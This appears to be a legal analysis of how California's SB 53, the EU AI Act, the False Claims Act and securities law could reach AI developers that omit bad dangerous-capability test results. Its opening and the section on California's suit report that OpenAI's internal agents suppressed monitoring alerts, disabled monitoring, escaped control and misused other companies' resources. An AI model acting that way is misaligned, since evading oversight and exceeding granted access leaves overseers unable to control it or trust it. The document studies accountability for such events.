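A later disclosure seems closer to the statute's wording. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI reported in October that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to tell the state would depend on how the agents did this and how much risk it revealed.

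Even legally required reports go to the state, not the public. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes. Their tests may be riskier, or the two companies may just be more candid.

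#### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that the investigation also covered other cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

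The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that what OpenAI told the public contradicted what it knew. OpenAI had said that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack it had ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

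Under SB 53, it matters a great deal whether OpenAI's managers knew about the escapes. If they did, they could hardly have repeated the assurances in good faith. If nobody had noticed the escapes, OpenAI could claim good faith, but the attorney general could ask whether it was reasonable to promise constant oversight without checking that it worked.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That choice makes sense because Bonta has asked the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct, while SB 53 offers only a capped penalty. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies include its published framework, the same facts might support an SB 53 claim.

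The complaint in the suit has already made public OpenAI's alleged admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been minor, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details about all of them. It allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major laboratory had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments.

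The figure became public within seven weeks of the September subpoena. By comparison, the government's complaint against Insect Shield came more than four years after the whistleblower sued. An attorney general who investigates openly doesn't have to keep a complaint under seal, so this route can be much faster. But it depends on an official deciding to act. Bonta's description of OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas also suggests that a determined company can still hold back a lot.

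In August, before the suit, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the law the year before, and that one expert thought stricter rules might also help the company by hindering competitors. OpenAI could both sincerely support stricter rules and want that advantage.

### California's audit laws don't require audits

An outside auditor could find a result like the 31% run without waiting for a whistleblower. Before passing SB 53, California legislators removed its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The state enacted two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither appears to restore that requirement.

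California's SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. An organisation can charge the developer it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for the designation. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

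The law gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, although the audit doesn't decide the case. Developers with good results may therefore want an audit, but those with bad results can avoid one. Audited developers don't have to publish the findings, and the verification organisations' annual reports to the state cover their own methods, governance and funding, not what they found at each company.

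CIO Dive describes the other law, AB 1405, as a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of a 2025 version, said the registry would prepare for audits that a future law might require. MLex (2026) also called the two laws a first step towards audit requirements. That seems fair, since a state can't sensibly order audits until it knows who is competent to do them.

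Auditors may not be free to tell the public what they find. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a March 2026 version of the bill prohibited unauthorised disclosure of information. If the final law kept that rule, an auditor who found a contradictory test result might have to rely on the developer to reveal it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't prescribe a standard set of tests. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

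The higher penalty for repeat violations makes sense because a large company could treat a single $1 million fine as a business expense. But New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Illinois enacted its own frontier-AI law, SB 315, in 2026.

### The European Union can demand the results

The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 by requiring testing directly. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

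The Act doesn't list the tests or set pass marks. A Code of Practice published in 2025 fills in some details. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a developer's tests should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers realistically could. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify relying on a 12% score from basic tools if a criminal could easily get better ones.

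Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fines apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information.

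The word "incomplete" means that if the Commission asks for every run of a biological-weapons test, a developer can't defend itself by saying that the 12% it handed over was accurate. But the Commission has to ask first, and the developer's answer goes to officials, who must protect trade secrets. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and test reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU is therefore better than California at getting results to an authority, but probably worse at getting them to the public.

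### What developers still choose for themselves

None of these laws specifies the testing details that can change a score most. In California, the developer chooses the tasks, the threshold, the supporting software, the number of attempts, and whether to test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The EU and its Code limit some of these choices, but people can still disagree about what the state of the art requires.

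Some of this freedom is justified because tests go out of date quickly. A statute that named a benchmark might force developers to keep running it long after every new model was passing it. A fixed public test would also be easier to train for. But neither reason justifies letting a developer leave out a relevant run after seeing the score.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the statement of principles, which commits them to "robust internal controls". If a company breaks this commitment, the accord gives nobody a right to see its test results. But a company that falsely claims to have kept it might violate SB 53, because that claim would be about how it manages risk.

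Federal pre-release testing is also voluntary. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. Officials can use this access to check developers' scores themselves. The public knows little about what the developers must hand over or what the government may publish, and the terms are now the subject of a lawsuit over access to records.

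Congress could replace these arrangements with binding duties, but the FRONTIER Act is still a bill and Senate negotiations haven't produced a law. A federal law could also weaken the state rules, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News.

### Lying to a federal agency

A developer that volunteers information to the federal government still has to tell the truth. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. This applies even if the speaker isn't under oath and no law requires the statement. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. If a developer's safety team told the federal institute that the model's highest score was 12%,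 while knowing about the 31% run, the people responsible could face prosecution.

A developer that hands over the 12% result but says nothing about other runs is much harder to prosecute. The same statute covers concealing a material fact, but courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose it. In 2008, a federal appeals court threw out concealment convictions against David Safavian, a former official who had asked his agency's ethics staff about a golf trip with a lobbyist. The court held that asking for advice did not oblige him to tell them every relevant fact. A developer in a voluntary testing programme could make a similar argument, unless its agreement with the government requires full disclosure.

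A crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise shows how much difference a mandatory report makes. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Federal safety regulators had ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise's report described the collision but left out the dragging.

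In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case on condition that the company meet their terms. It had already agreed to pay the safety regulator a $1.5 million civil penalty. Prosecutors relied on a related law against falsifying records, not Section 1001.

Cruise's report was a half-truth, and the omission was easy to identify because the company had to describe what happened in the crash. No comparable federal order requires an AI developer to describe every run of a dangerous-capability test. The regulator could also compare Cruise's report with evidence from the crash, including a woman's injuries and video from the car, while a hidden test score may leave no trace outside the company.

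### The 31% result under SB 53

Suppose the developer whose system card reported 12% and left out 31% is large enough to face penalties under SB 53, and its test measures how much the model helps with biological weapons. The developer writes in the card, "Our testing shows that the model remains below our threshold." This half-truth is a statement about catastrophic risk, so SB 53's ban on misleading statements about such risk seems to cover it.

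The omission is probably material too. The developer chose 20% as the score at which it would treat the model as dangerous, so it can't easily argue that a score of 31% wouldn't have mattered. That argument would be more plausible if the hidden score had been 15%, because both results would then have led to the same decision.

The parties would mainly dispute whether the good-faith exception applies. The developer would have a strong defence if the better tools had leaked answers and someone had recorded this before publication. Its defence would be weak if a manager had written that the 31% figure would delay the launch. The case would be hardest to decide if the person who wrote the card had never heard of the second run. She would have acted in good faith, but the company may have been unreasonable to publish such a broad claim without asking its own test teams.

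Suppose instead that the developer had written only "The model scored 12% with basic tools" in the card. This is much less likely to mislead. But the developer may still have violated SB 53 if the second run was part of an assessment under its framework, because it must summarise the results of those assessments in its transparency report. The same applies if the developer left the test out of the card entirely. An omission that would otherwise be lawful can therefore violate SB 53, depending on what the developer promised in its framework.

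The developer might also have broken its framework by releasing the model without the safeguards that a score above 20% required. The attorney general could then allege a misleading statement, an inadequate report and a failure to follow the framework. If a court treated these as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, although the developer would argue that they were a single omission.

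Only the attorney general's office could bring that case under SB 53. An employee who knew about the run could report it, with some protection against retaliation, but her report would be exempt from public-records disclosure. The public would probably first learn about the 31% from the attorney general's complaint, if he decided to file one.

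## Can the False Claims Act reach an AI developer?

The False Claims Act reaches an AI developer only if someone asks the federal government for money. A false statement about safety to millions of private subscribers isn't enough, so the first question is what federal agencies buy from developers.

### What federal agencies buy

In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* gives their term as two years. The department initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. A developer's liability depends on what it has billed, which may be far less than the $200 million maximum.

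The terms of AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon were hidden until a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the deals cover services as well as software. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" and to take part in simulated crises with officials. Later versions of the contracts added more items, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

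The Pentagon then wanted the models on its classified networks. Anthropic would not agree without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed in February 2026. By May the department had agreements with seven companies, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for some models. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced that agencies could get OpenAI's or Anthropic's chatbot for $1, and Google and xAI soon offered theirs for less than 50 cents. Agencies can also use a model through a cloud company that bills them for it. The developer then doesn't invoice the government, but it could still be liable for causing the cloud company to submit a false claim. The government used the same theory of liability against Toyobo over its fibre.

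### Do the contracts mention safety tests?

All four companies promised to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to provide "risk forecasting" about the dangers of future models. One version of OpenAI's contract also lists testing and evaluating models for national security work. These terms matter to a relator because they require the developer to describe its test results to a paying customer. If a developer left its worst score out of a briefing, an employee could compare the slides with the test log.

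But The Intercept quotes no term that requires a system card, compliance with a safety framework, or a maximum score on a dangerous-capability test. Such a term might have been redacted. The government completely blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, while the documents released about Google and xAI have no such section.

It can be hard even to establish what a developer promised, as a dispute over one clause shows. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording, and the Pentagon said no active contract with OpenAI contained it.

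Even as a rejected draft, the clause makes a relator's case harder. Developers often present refusals as a safety feature. If a developer exaggerated how reliably its model refuses dangerous requests, a customer that had asked for fewer refusals could hardly claim that it paid because of the exaggeration.

Civilian purchases may give relators more grounds for a claim. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors of language models for certain documents, including model or system cards. The instruction was part of a campaign against political bias in AI and had little to do with weapons. Still, it means developers give federal buyers a document they otherwise publish voluntarily.

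### Three ways to argue that the 31% result made a claim false

Suppose a federal health agency pays $30 million to use the model from the earlier example for a year. The model's system card reports a result of 12% on a biological-weapons test and omits the 31% run. The developer bills the agency $2.5 million a month, and every invoice correctly states the agency's usage.

#### An express false statement

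The simplest case is when the agency asks for the result directly. If the bidding form requires the highest score from any internal run, and the developer enters 12% despite a higher score in its test log, the log proves that the answer is false.

The case is harder to make if the developer only published the system card on its website. The Act covers a false statement that is material to a false claim, and since Congress amended it in 2009, the relator doesn't have to show that the company intended the statement to get the government to pay. A public system card could therefore count. But the relator still needs a false claim, and the invoices are accurate, so she would have to combine the card with one of the other two theories.

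She would also have to show who at the company knew the form was false. The employee who filled it in might never have heard of the 31% run, and the engineers who ran it might never have heard of the form. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. The relator would have a stronger case with an email that told one manager about both the run and the form, or with evidence that the company recklessly avoided asking its test teams.

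#### Implied certification

Suppose the contract requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, and the framework calls for extra safeguards above 20%. If the developer keeps sending invoices without adding those safeguards, the relator can argue that each invoice is misleading because it omits the breach, as the clinic's bills did in *Escobar*.

The outcome could depend on the invoice's wording. "One month of access, supplied in accordance with the contract's safety terms" is a half-truth. "Model usage, June: $2.5 million" makes no specific claim about safety, and the Supreme Court has left open whether such a bare request for payment can mislead by omission. If the contract doesn't mention the framework at all, the theory probably fails, because the relator would have to argue, wrongly, that a low score on a weapons test is as basic to a chatbot as firing is to a gun.

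#### Fraudulent inducement

Under this theory, the relator argues that the developer won the contract with a false statement, so even accurate invoices under that contract count as false claims. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in *Marcus v. Hess* (1943), a case about electrical contractors who had rigged bids for public works around Pittsburgh. The contractors did the work, but the Court held that their fraud extended to every payment.

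This seems to fit AI best, because a developer's bills will usually be accurate and it is most likely to mislead in its sales claims. If the health agency collected system cards from the bidders and chose this developer partly because its model was "below our threshold", the relator has a decent case.

However, a system card published in 2026 can't have induced a contract signed in July 2025, so the relator would need a later decision that the card could have influenced, such as an amendment, a renewal or an order for the new model.

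A promise is also a weaker basis for a claim than a test result, as the suit against Detroit showed. A relator relying on "We will follow our framework" would have to show that the developer never intended to follow it.

### The cybersecurity cases

No court appears to have ruled on a False Claims Act suit over a system card. The nearest precedents concern cybersecurity, where companies, like AI developers, make claims about their software and systems that customers can't easily check. The Justice Department began a programme against cybersecurity fraud in 2021.

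#### Aerojet Rocketdyne

Aerojet Rocketdyne made rocket engines and other propulsion systems for the Defense Department and NASA. Its contracts required it to meet certain standards for protecting sensitive technical data on its computers. Brian Markus, who ran cybersecurity compliance there, concluded that the company fell well short of those standards. He refused to sign off on its compliance, lost his job in 2015, and filed a qui tam suit.

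The government declined to intervene, so Markus pursued the case alone. Aerojet argued that it had told its customers it didn't fully comply and they had bought from it anyway, a defense any AI developer would want to use. Judge William Shubb refused to dismiss the case on that ground in 2019 because Markus alleged that Aerojet had disclosed only part of the problem, and officials who accepted a few missing controls might not have accepted all of them.

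Only the fraudulent-inducement claim reached trial, in April 2022, and the company settled on the second day for $9 million. Markus received $2.61 million of that without having to prove that a hacker had stolen anything.

#### Illumina

Illumina sells machines that read DNA. The government alleged that from 2016 to 2023, the company sold federal agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. Illumina had allegedly claimed that the software met cybersecurity standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A former Illumina director brought the qui tam suit. Illumina denied the allegations and paid $9.8 million in July 2025.

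The government's position was that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Constantine Cannon, which represents whistleblowers, concludes that the risk of a breach is now enough for the government to act. That seems right about what the Justice Department will pursue, but a settlement doesn't bind any judge. The government's position would help a relator in an AI case argue that the agency paid for a model with a certain level of risk and got a riskier one, even if nobody had misused it.

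#### Scores that companies give themselves

A misstated cybersecurity score is an even closer parallel to a misreported AI test. Defence contractors that handle sensitive data have to check themselves against a federal list of 110 security controls and enter their score in a government database. Cantrell, Cullinan and Farrell, three construction lawyers, identify misstated scores as a likely subject of future suits.

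The contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated the true score as −142. The company didn't correct the database until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and it settled a qui tam suit for $4.6 million in 2025. This closely resembles the example of the 12% and 31% figures, since in both a company reported a good number and left it in place after receiving a much worse one.

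The first cybersecurity case that the government took over from a whistleblower was against the Georgia Institute of Technology. *What to Know (and Do) About DOJ’s Efforts to Identify and Prosecute* (Nannis, 2024) dates the government's intervention to August 2024. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for an imaginary computer system instead of the ones its researchers used. The university settled for $875,000 without admitting liability. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it tested a heavily restricted model and let an agency believe that the score applied to the version the agency was buying.

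A relator would have trouble applying these cases to AI because they all involved an outside standard. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, describes the government's target as the gap between what contractors certify and what they do. That gap is easy to measure when a federal document lists 110 controls. An AI developer writes its own test and picks its own threshold, so it can argue about what the score was supposed to mean. That argument is weaker if the developer put its threshold in writing before running the test.

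### The dispute over Rhombus Power

The defence company Rhombus Power has faced public accusations of overselling AI. It sells software that predicts events such as missile launches and border clashes. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said it had forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day".

*How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (October 2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. The article draws on emails, military assessments and interviews with officials and former employees. Staff in at least one military command believed the company was using its friendships with senior leaders to cover up the product's failures. In November 2026, Federal News Network discussed the article with its reporter, Kyle Rempfer, in *Did a well-connected defense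 AI company mislead military commands*.

A former Rhombus vice president, Douglas Woodall, sued the company in the summer of 2026. He alleges that it failed to report foreign contacts and mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do. Rhombus says an outside law firm investigated his allegations and found no evidence to corroborate them. Companies usually choose and pay the law firms that conduct these investigations, so the finding should carry limited weight.

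Woodall's suit doesn't appear to be qui tam. Its title names him as the plaintiff, while a relator sues in the name of the United States, and POGO doesn't describe it as a False Claims Act case. The passage about inflated capabilities also concerns products sold overseas. Federal money may still be involved, since POGO reports that American taxpayers financed one of Rhombus's foreign sales.

The evidence also differs from a hidden laboratory result, because the main question is how often the software's forecasts came true. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* reports Roy's claim that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions one product made in 2023, or 78%, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. If a country launches missiles on 20 days a year, software that predicts "no launch" every day will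 be right about 95% of the time but miss every launch.

A relator could test the 78% figure if she had the full list of predictions, with the date of each one and the rule for scoring it, because vague forecasts are easy to count as successes afterwards. The military's own assessments are good evidence that the product disappointed, but they also show that some officials knew it. If their commands kept paying, Rhombus could use the argument Merck used to win the mumps vaccine case.

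### How much would a developer have to pay?

In the health agency example, if the agency paid $30 million for a model that was worth nothing to it, the Act would triple that loss to $90 million, the most the developer could owe in damages. The 12 invoices could add penalties of $14,308 to $28,619 each, at the rates set in 2025, for a total of at most about $343,000. If the government intervenes, the relator's 15% to 25% share of the $90 million would be $13.5 million to $22.5 million.

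A court is unlikely to treat the model as worthless, because the agency's staff used it all year. In a 1976 case about falsely marked electron tubes in army radio kits, the Supreme Court described the loss as the difference between the tubes' actual value and the value they would have had if they had met the specification. If the agency got $24 million of value from the model despite the hidden risk, its loss would be $6 million and the tripled damages $18 million, of which the relator would get $2.7 million to $4.5 million.

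Someone has to estimate that remaining value, and the two sides' figures will differ widely. The developer will point out that the model wrote the same summaries and answered the same questions as it would have with a true score of 12%. In the SAIC case, the appeals court threw out a damages award because the trial judge had told the jury to ignore the value of the work the company had done.

The relator's best reply comes from the Aerojet case, where Markus argued that the government had paid for secure handling of its data as well as for rocket engines. An agency that paid extra for a low-risk model could argue that it never got part of what it bought. A court can also award full damages when the government gets nothing it can use. In 2009, another appeals court let the government recover three times the full amount of research grants that a battery company had won with false statements.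 A relator might compare paying for a failed AI prototype to those grants, though the Pentagon would presumably have learned something from the prototype.

If an agency loses the full price of a one-dollar licence, triple damages come to $3, and a single invoice adds one penalty. Even at the highest relator's share of 30%, an employee would receive less than $9,000 for risking her career, so few lawyers would take the case for a share of the proceeds. Agencies can pursue smaller frauds themselves under a law passed in December 2024, but that procedure doesn't let an employee sue on the government's behalf.

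A $1 first-year licence may lead to a larger claim later, because the developer presumably hopes to charge the full price once the agency's staff depend on the model. If the same misleading card helps the developer win the renewal, the relator can sue over the larger payments.

### What would the developer say in its defence?

#### "The agency knew that AI is unreliable"

Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect developers to argue that agencies accept some uncertainty when they buy a new technology. Both work at a law firm, and they think the argument could defeat materiality even when a company has made false claims about its model. Developers have good evidence for this argument at the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered faster but riskier ways of buying new technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic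 Scientists (2026).

The Pentagon has also used a model despite its well-known faults. The New Republic's *Pentagon Used Elon Musk’s Notoriously Bad Grok AI to Bomb Iran* quotes a sworn statement in which the department's chief AI officer said that the military had used xAI's Grok in strikes on 2,000 targets. Grok had already produced antisemitic rants in public. A developer could argue that an agency that tolerates this would not care about one more bad test score.

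This is a good defence against complaints that a model makes mistakes, but it is much weaker when a developer has hidden a specific result. A buyer who accepts that a model might make mistakes hasn't agreed to let the developer hide test results. Judge Shubb's reasoning about Aerojet's partial disclosure supports the relator on this point, although he was only deciding whether the case could continue.

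Fina and Suzor also suggest that developers could plead ignorance, since nobody fully understands how a model produces its answers. That might work if a deployed model drifted in a way its maker had never seen. It wouldn't help with the 31% run, because the developer can know the score without understanding what caused it.

A developer might also argue that officials make the final decisions, so any harm comes from human judgment and not from the model. This seems largely irrelevant, because the Act is about whether a falsehood led the government to pay. The government has lost that money whether or not an official later made a bad decision.

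#### "The agency tested the model itself"

Some federal officials test models before release under voluntary agreements. If they had found a score near 31% and the health agency had kept buying, the developer would have a very strong defence.

But officials may have run a different test, or used the same basic tools that produced 12%. Their work would then hurt the developer in one respect, by showing that the government cared about the answer. The testers and the buyers may also work for different departments. A score in a file at the Commerce Department doesn't show that anyone at the health agency had actual knowledge of it when paying the bills.

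If a model runs on classified networks, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, as it did in Schwartz's suit, and keep the test records out of court.

#### "Nobody at the agency relied on the system card"

This is probably the developer's best defence. Agencies buy chatbots to draft letters, search documents and write code. A contracting officer who compares prices and security approvals may never open a system card, and so never see its page on biological weapons.

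A relator can show materiality without finding an official who read the card. But fraudulent inducement, the theory that fits AI best, requires some link between the falsehood and the decision to sign the contract. That link is missing if nobody involved in the purchase saw the card or heard about its contents.

Public boasts about a contract have the same weakness. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports one comparison OpenAI made while defending its agreement. Even if the comparison was unfair, it can't have misled the Pentagon about a contract the Pentagon had negotiated and signed.

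The defence depends on what the hidden test measured. An agency that buys a model to help with correspondence can plausibly say that a weapons score made no difference to it. The defence would be weaker if the test showed that outsiders could trick the model into leaking its users' files, because any agency that lets a model read its documents would want to see that result before paying.

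## Can securities law reach a misleading safety claim?

A developer that never bills the federal government still has to raise money, and it's illegal to mislead investors about something important to their decision. A case can start from what the company told people while they were buying its shares, even if no law requires the safety test or sets a pass mark.

Securities fraud law applies to private companies as well as those on a stock exchange. Theranos was private when it raised more than $700 million for a machine that supposedly ran a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the machine could run only a few of those tests and that Theranos did most of its testing on other manufacturers' equipment. In 2022, a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding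 patients.

### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

Investors mostly rely on two provisions. Rule 10b-5 is the general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities. Section 11 covers the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. The SEC can also bring its own cases.

| | Investor suit under Rule 10b-5(b) | Investor suit under Section 11 | SEC enforcement |
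|---|---|---|---|
| Which statements count | Any that could be expected to reach investors | Only those in the registration statement | Both kinds |
| Is silence enough? | No | Yes, if the law required the missing fact | Yes, if the law required the missing fact |
| What the company must have known | That the statement was misleading, or it was reckless about this | Nothing | Carelessness is enough for some charges |
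| Loss | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | The company must prove that something else caused it | None needed |

Under *Macquarie*, the fuel-storage case, a developer that has never commented on its biological-weapons tests can keep a bad score from investors without breaching Rule 10b-5(b). Section 11 is stricter because SEC rules require a company to describe the main factors that make its shares risky. A known danger that could stop a major product launch might be one of them.

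Rule 10b-5 seems to cover system cards, although developers might argue that it doesn't because they write them mainly for customers and researchers. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that investors in Carter-Wallace could base a claim on advertisements for its epilepsy drug in medical journals, because stock analysts might use such detailed material to value the company. Analysts have at least as much reason to read the system card for a developer's main product. The Carter-Wallace investors later lost because they hadn't shown fraudulent intent.

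### "We believe our model is safe"

Developers can present a safety conclusion as an opinion, which makes it harder to challenge. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under Section 11.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can be misleading if the company omits facts about how it reached it, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if its lawyers advised it otherwise.

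By the same reasoning, "We believe our model is below our danger threshold" implies that the developer tested the model properly and got no serious result pointing the other way. But investors can't expect every fact to support an opinion. In the Court's example, leaving out a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved wouldn't mislead anyone. If one run out of forty gave 31%, and it came from an engineer's unfinished script, the developer could compare that result to the junior lawyer's doubts. The comparison would be much less convincing if the developer had run the test only twice.

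In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled for Sanofi in a case like this over its multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada. Sanofi had expressed optimism about FDA approval without telling investors that the agency had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The court ruled for the company partly because the investors were sophisticated and already knew that the trials weren't fully blinded. That reasoning is less helpful to a developer whose test results are unpublished, because investors can't know about them.

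A claim can also be too vague to sue over. Courts call this puffery and usually dismiss suits over statements such as "safety is at the heart of what we do", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Grok, the chatbot made by its subsidiary xAI, as "truth-seeking", which is probably puffery too. A statement such as "The model scored 12%, below our threshold of 20%" clearly isn't, so a cautious lawyer may advise a developer to describe safety in general terms and leave out specific figures.

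### Boeing's assurance about the 737 MAX

The closest precedent for a hidden safety finding involves the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, one crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. A month later, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" in a press release. According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the plane's flight-control software posed an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

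In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle the SEC's charges of misleading investors. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The charges required only negligence, so the SEC didn't have to show that anyone had meant to deceive.

The SEC's case depended on the contrast between the press release and the internal review, much as a case about the 12% and 31% results would. The SEC also published the review's findings in its order, so this settlement was better for disclosure than 3M's. But a plane had already crashed by the time Boeing gave the assurance, and the 737 MAX was vital to the company. The SEC would probably find it much harder to bring a case over a bad test score if the model hadn't hurt anyone.

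### Reporting to the SEC

An employee who has seen the 31% result can report it to the SEC under a programme Congress created in 2010. Contractors, customers and people in other countries can also report, but companies can't, so Moldex, which reported 3M's earplugs, couldn't have received an award this way. A whistleblower can report anonymously through a lawyer, but she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.

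If a whistleblower's information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, she receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. On a penalty the size of Boeing's, that would be $20 million to $60 million. In 2023, one whistleblower received $279 million. The award doesn't depend on a federal contract, so an employee whose company sells its model to agencies for $1 may receive far more under securities law than under the False Claims Act.

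Directors, officers, and compliance and audit staff often have to report internally and wait 120 days before they can qualify for an SEC whistleblower award. This could affect someone whose job is to check that the developer follows its safety framework, but probably not an engineer who runs the tests. Federal law restricts retaliation against whistleblowers, and it restricts agreements that stop them from contacting the SEC.

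The programme does much less than a qui tam suit to inform the public. If the SEC does nothing, the whistleblower can't sue the company on the government's behalf. The SEC must withhold information that could identify her, and it normally investigates in private. Most qui tam complaints eventually become public, but a tip that the SEC doesn't pursue may never become public.

### Companies that exaggerated their AI

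The SEC has punished companies for false claims about AI. Cohen Milstein's *Whistleblower Alert* (2025), from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, refers to "substantial monetary penalties" for Delphia, Global Predictions and Rimar Capital, which seems an overstatement. In March 2024, Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 for claiming that its AI used clients' data to pick investments, which it didn't. Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", agreed to pay $175,000. Neither penalty was large enough for a whistleblower award.

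Presto Automation, a Nasdaq-listed company, sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto first failed to disclose that another company supplied the speech recognition. Presto then claimed that its own version removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC settled the case in January 2025 without a fine, citing Presto's cooperation and weak finances.

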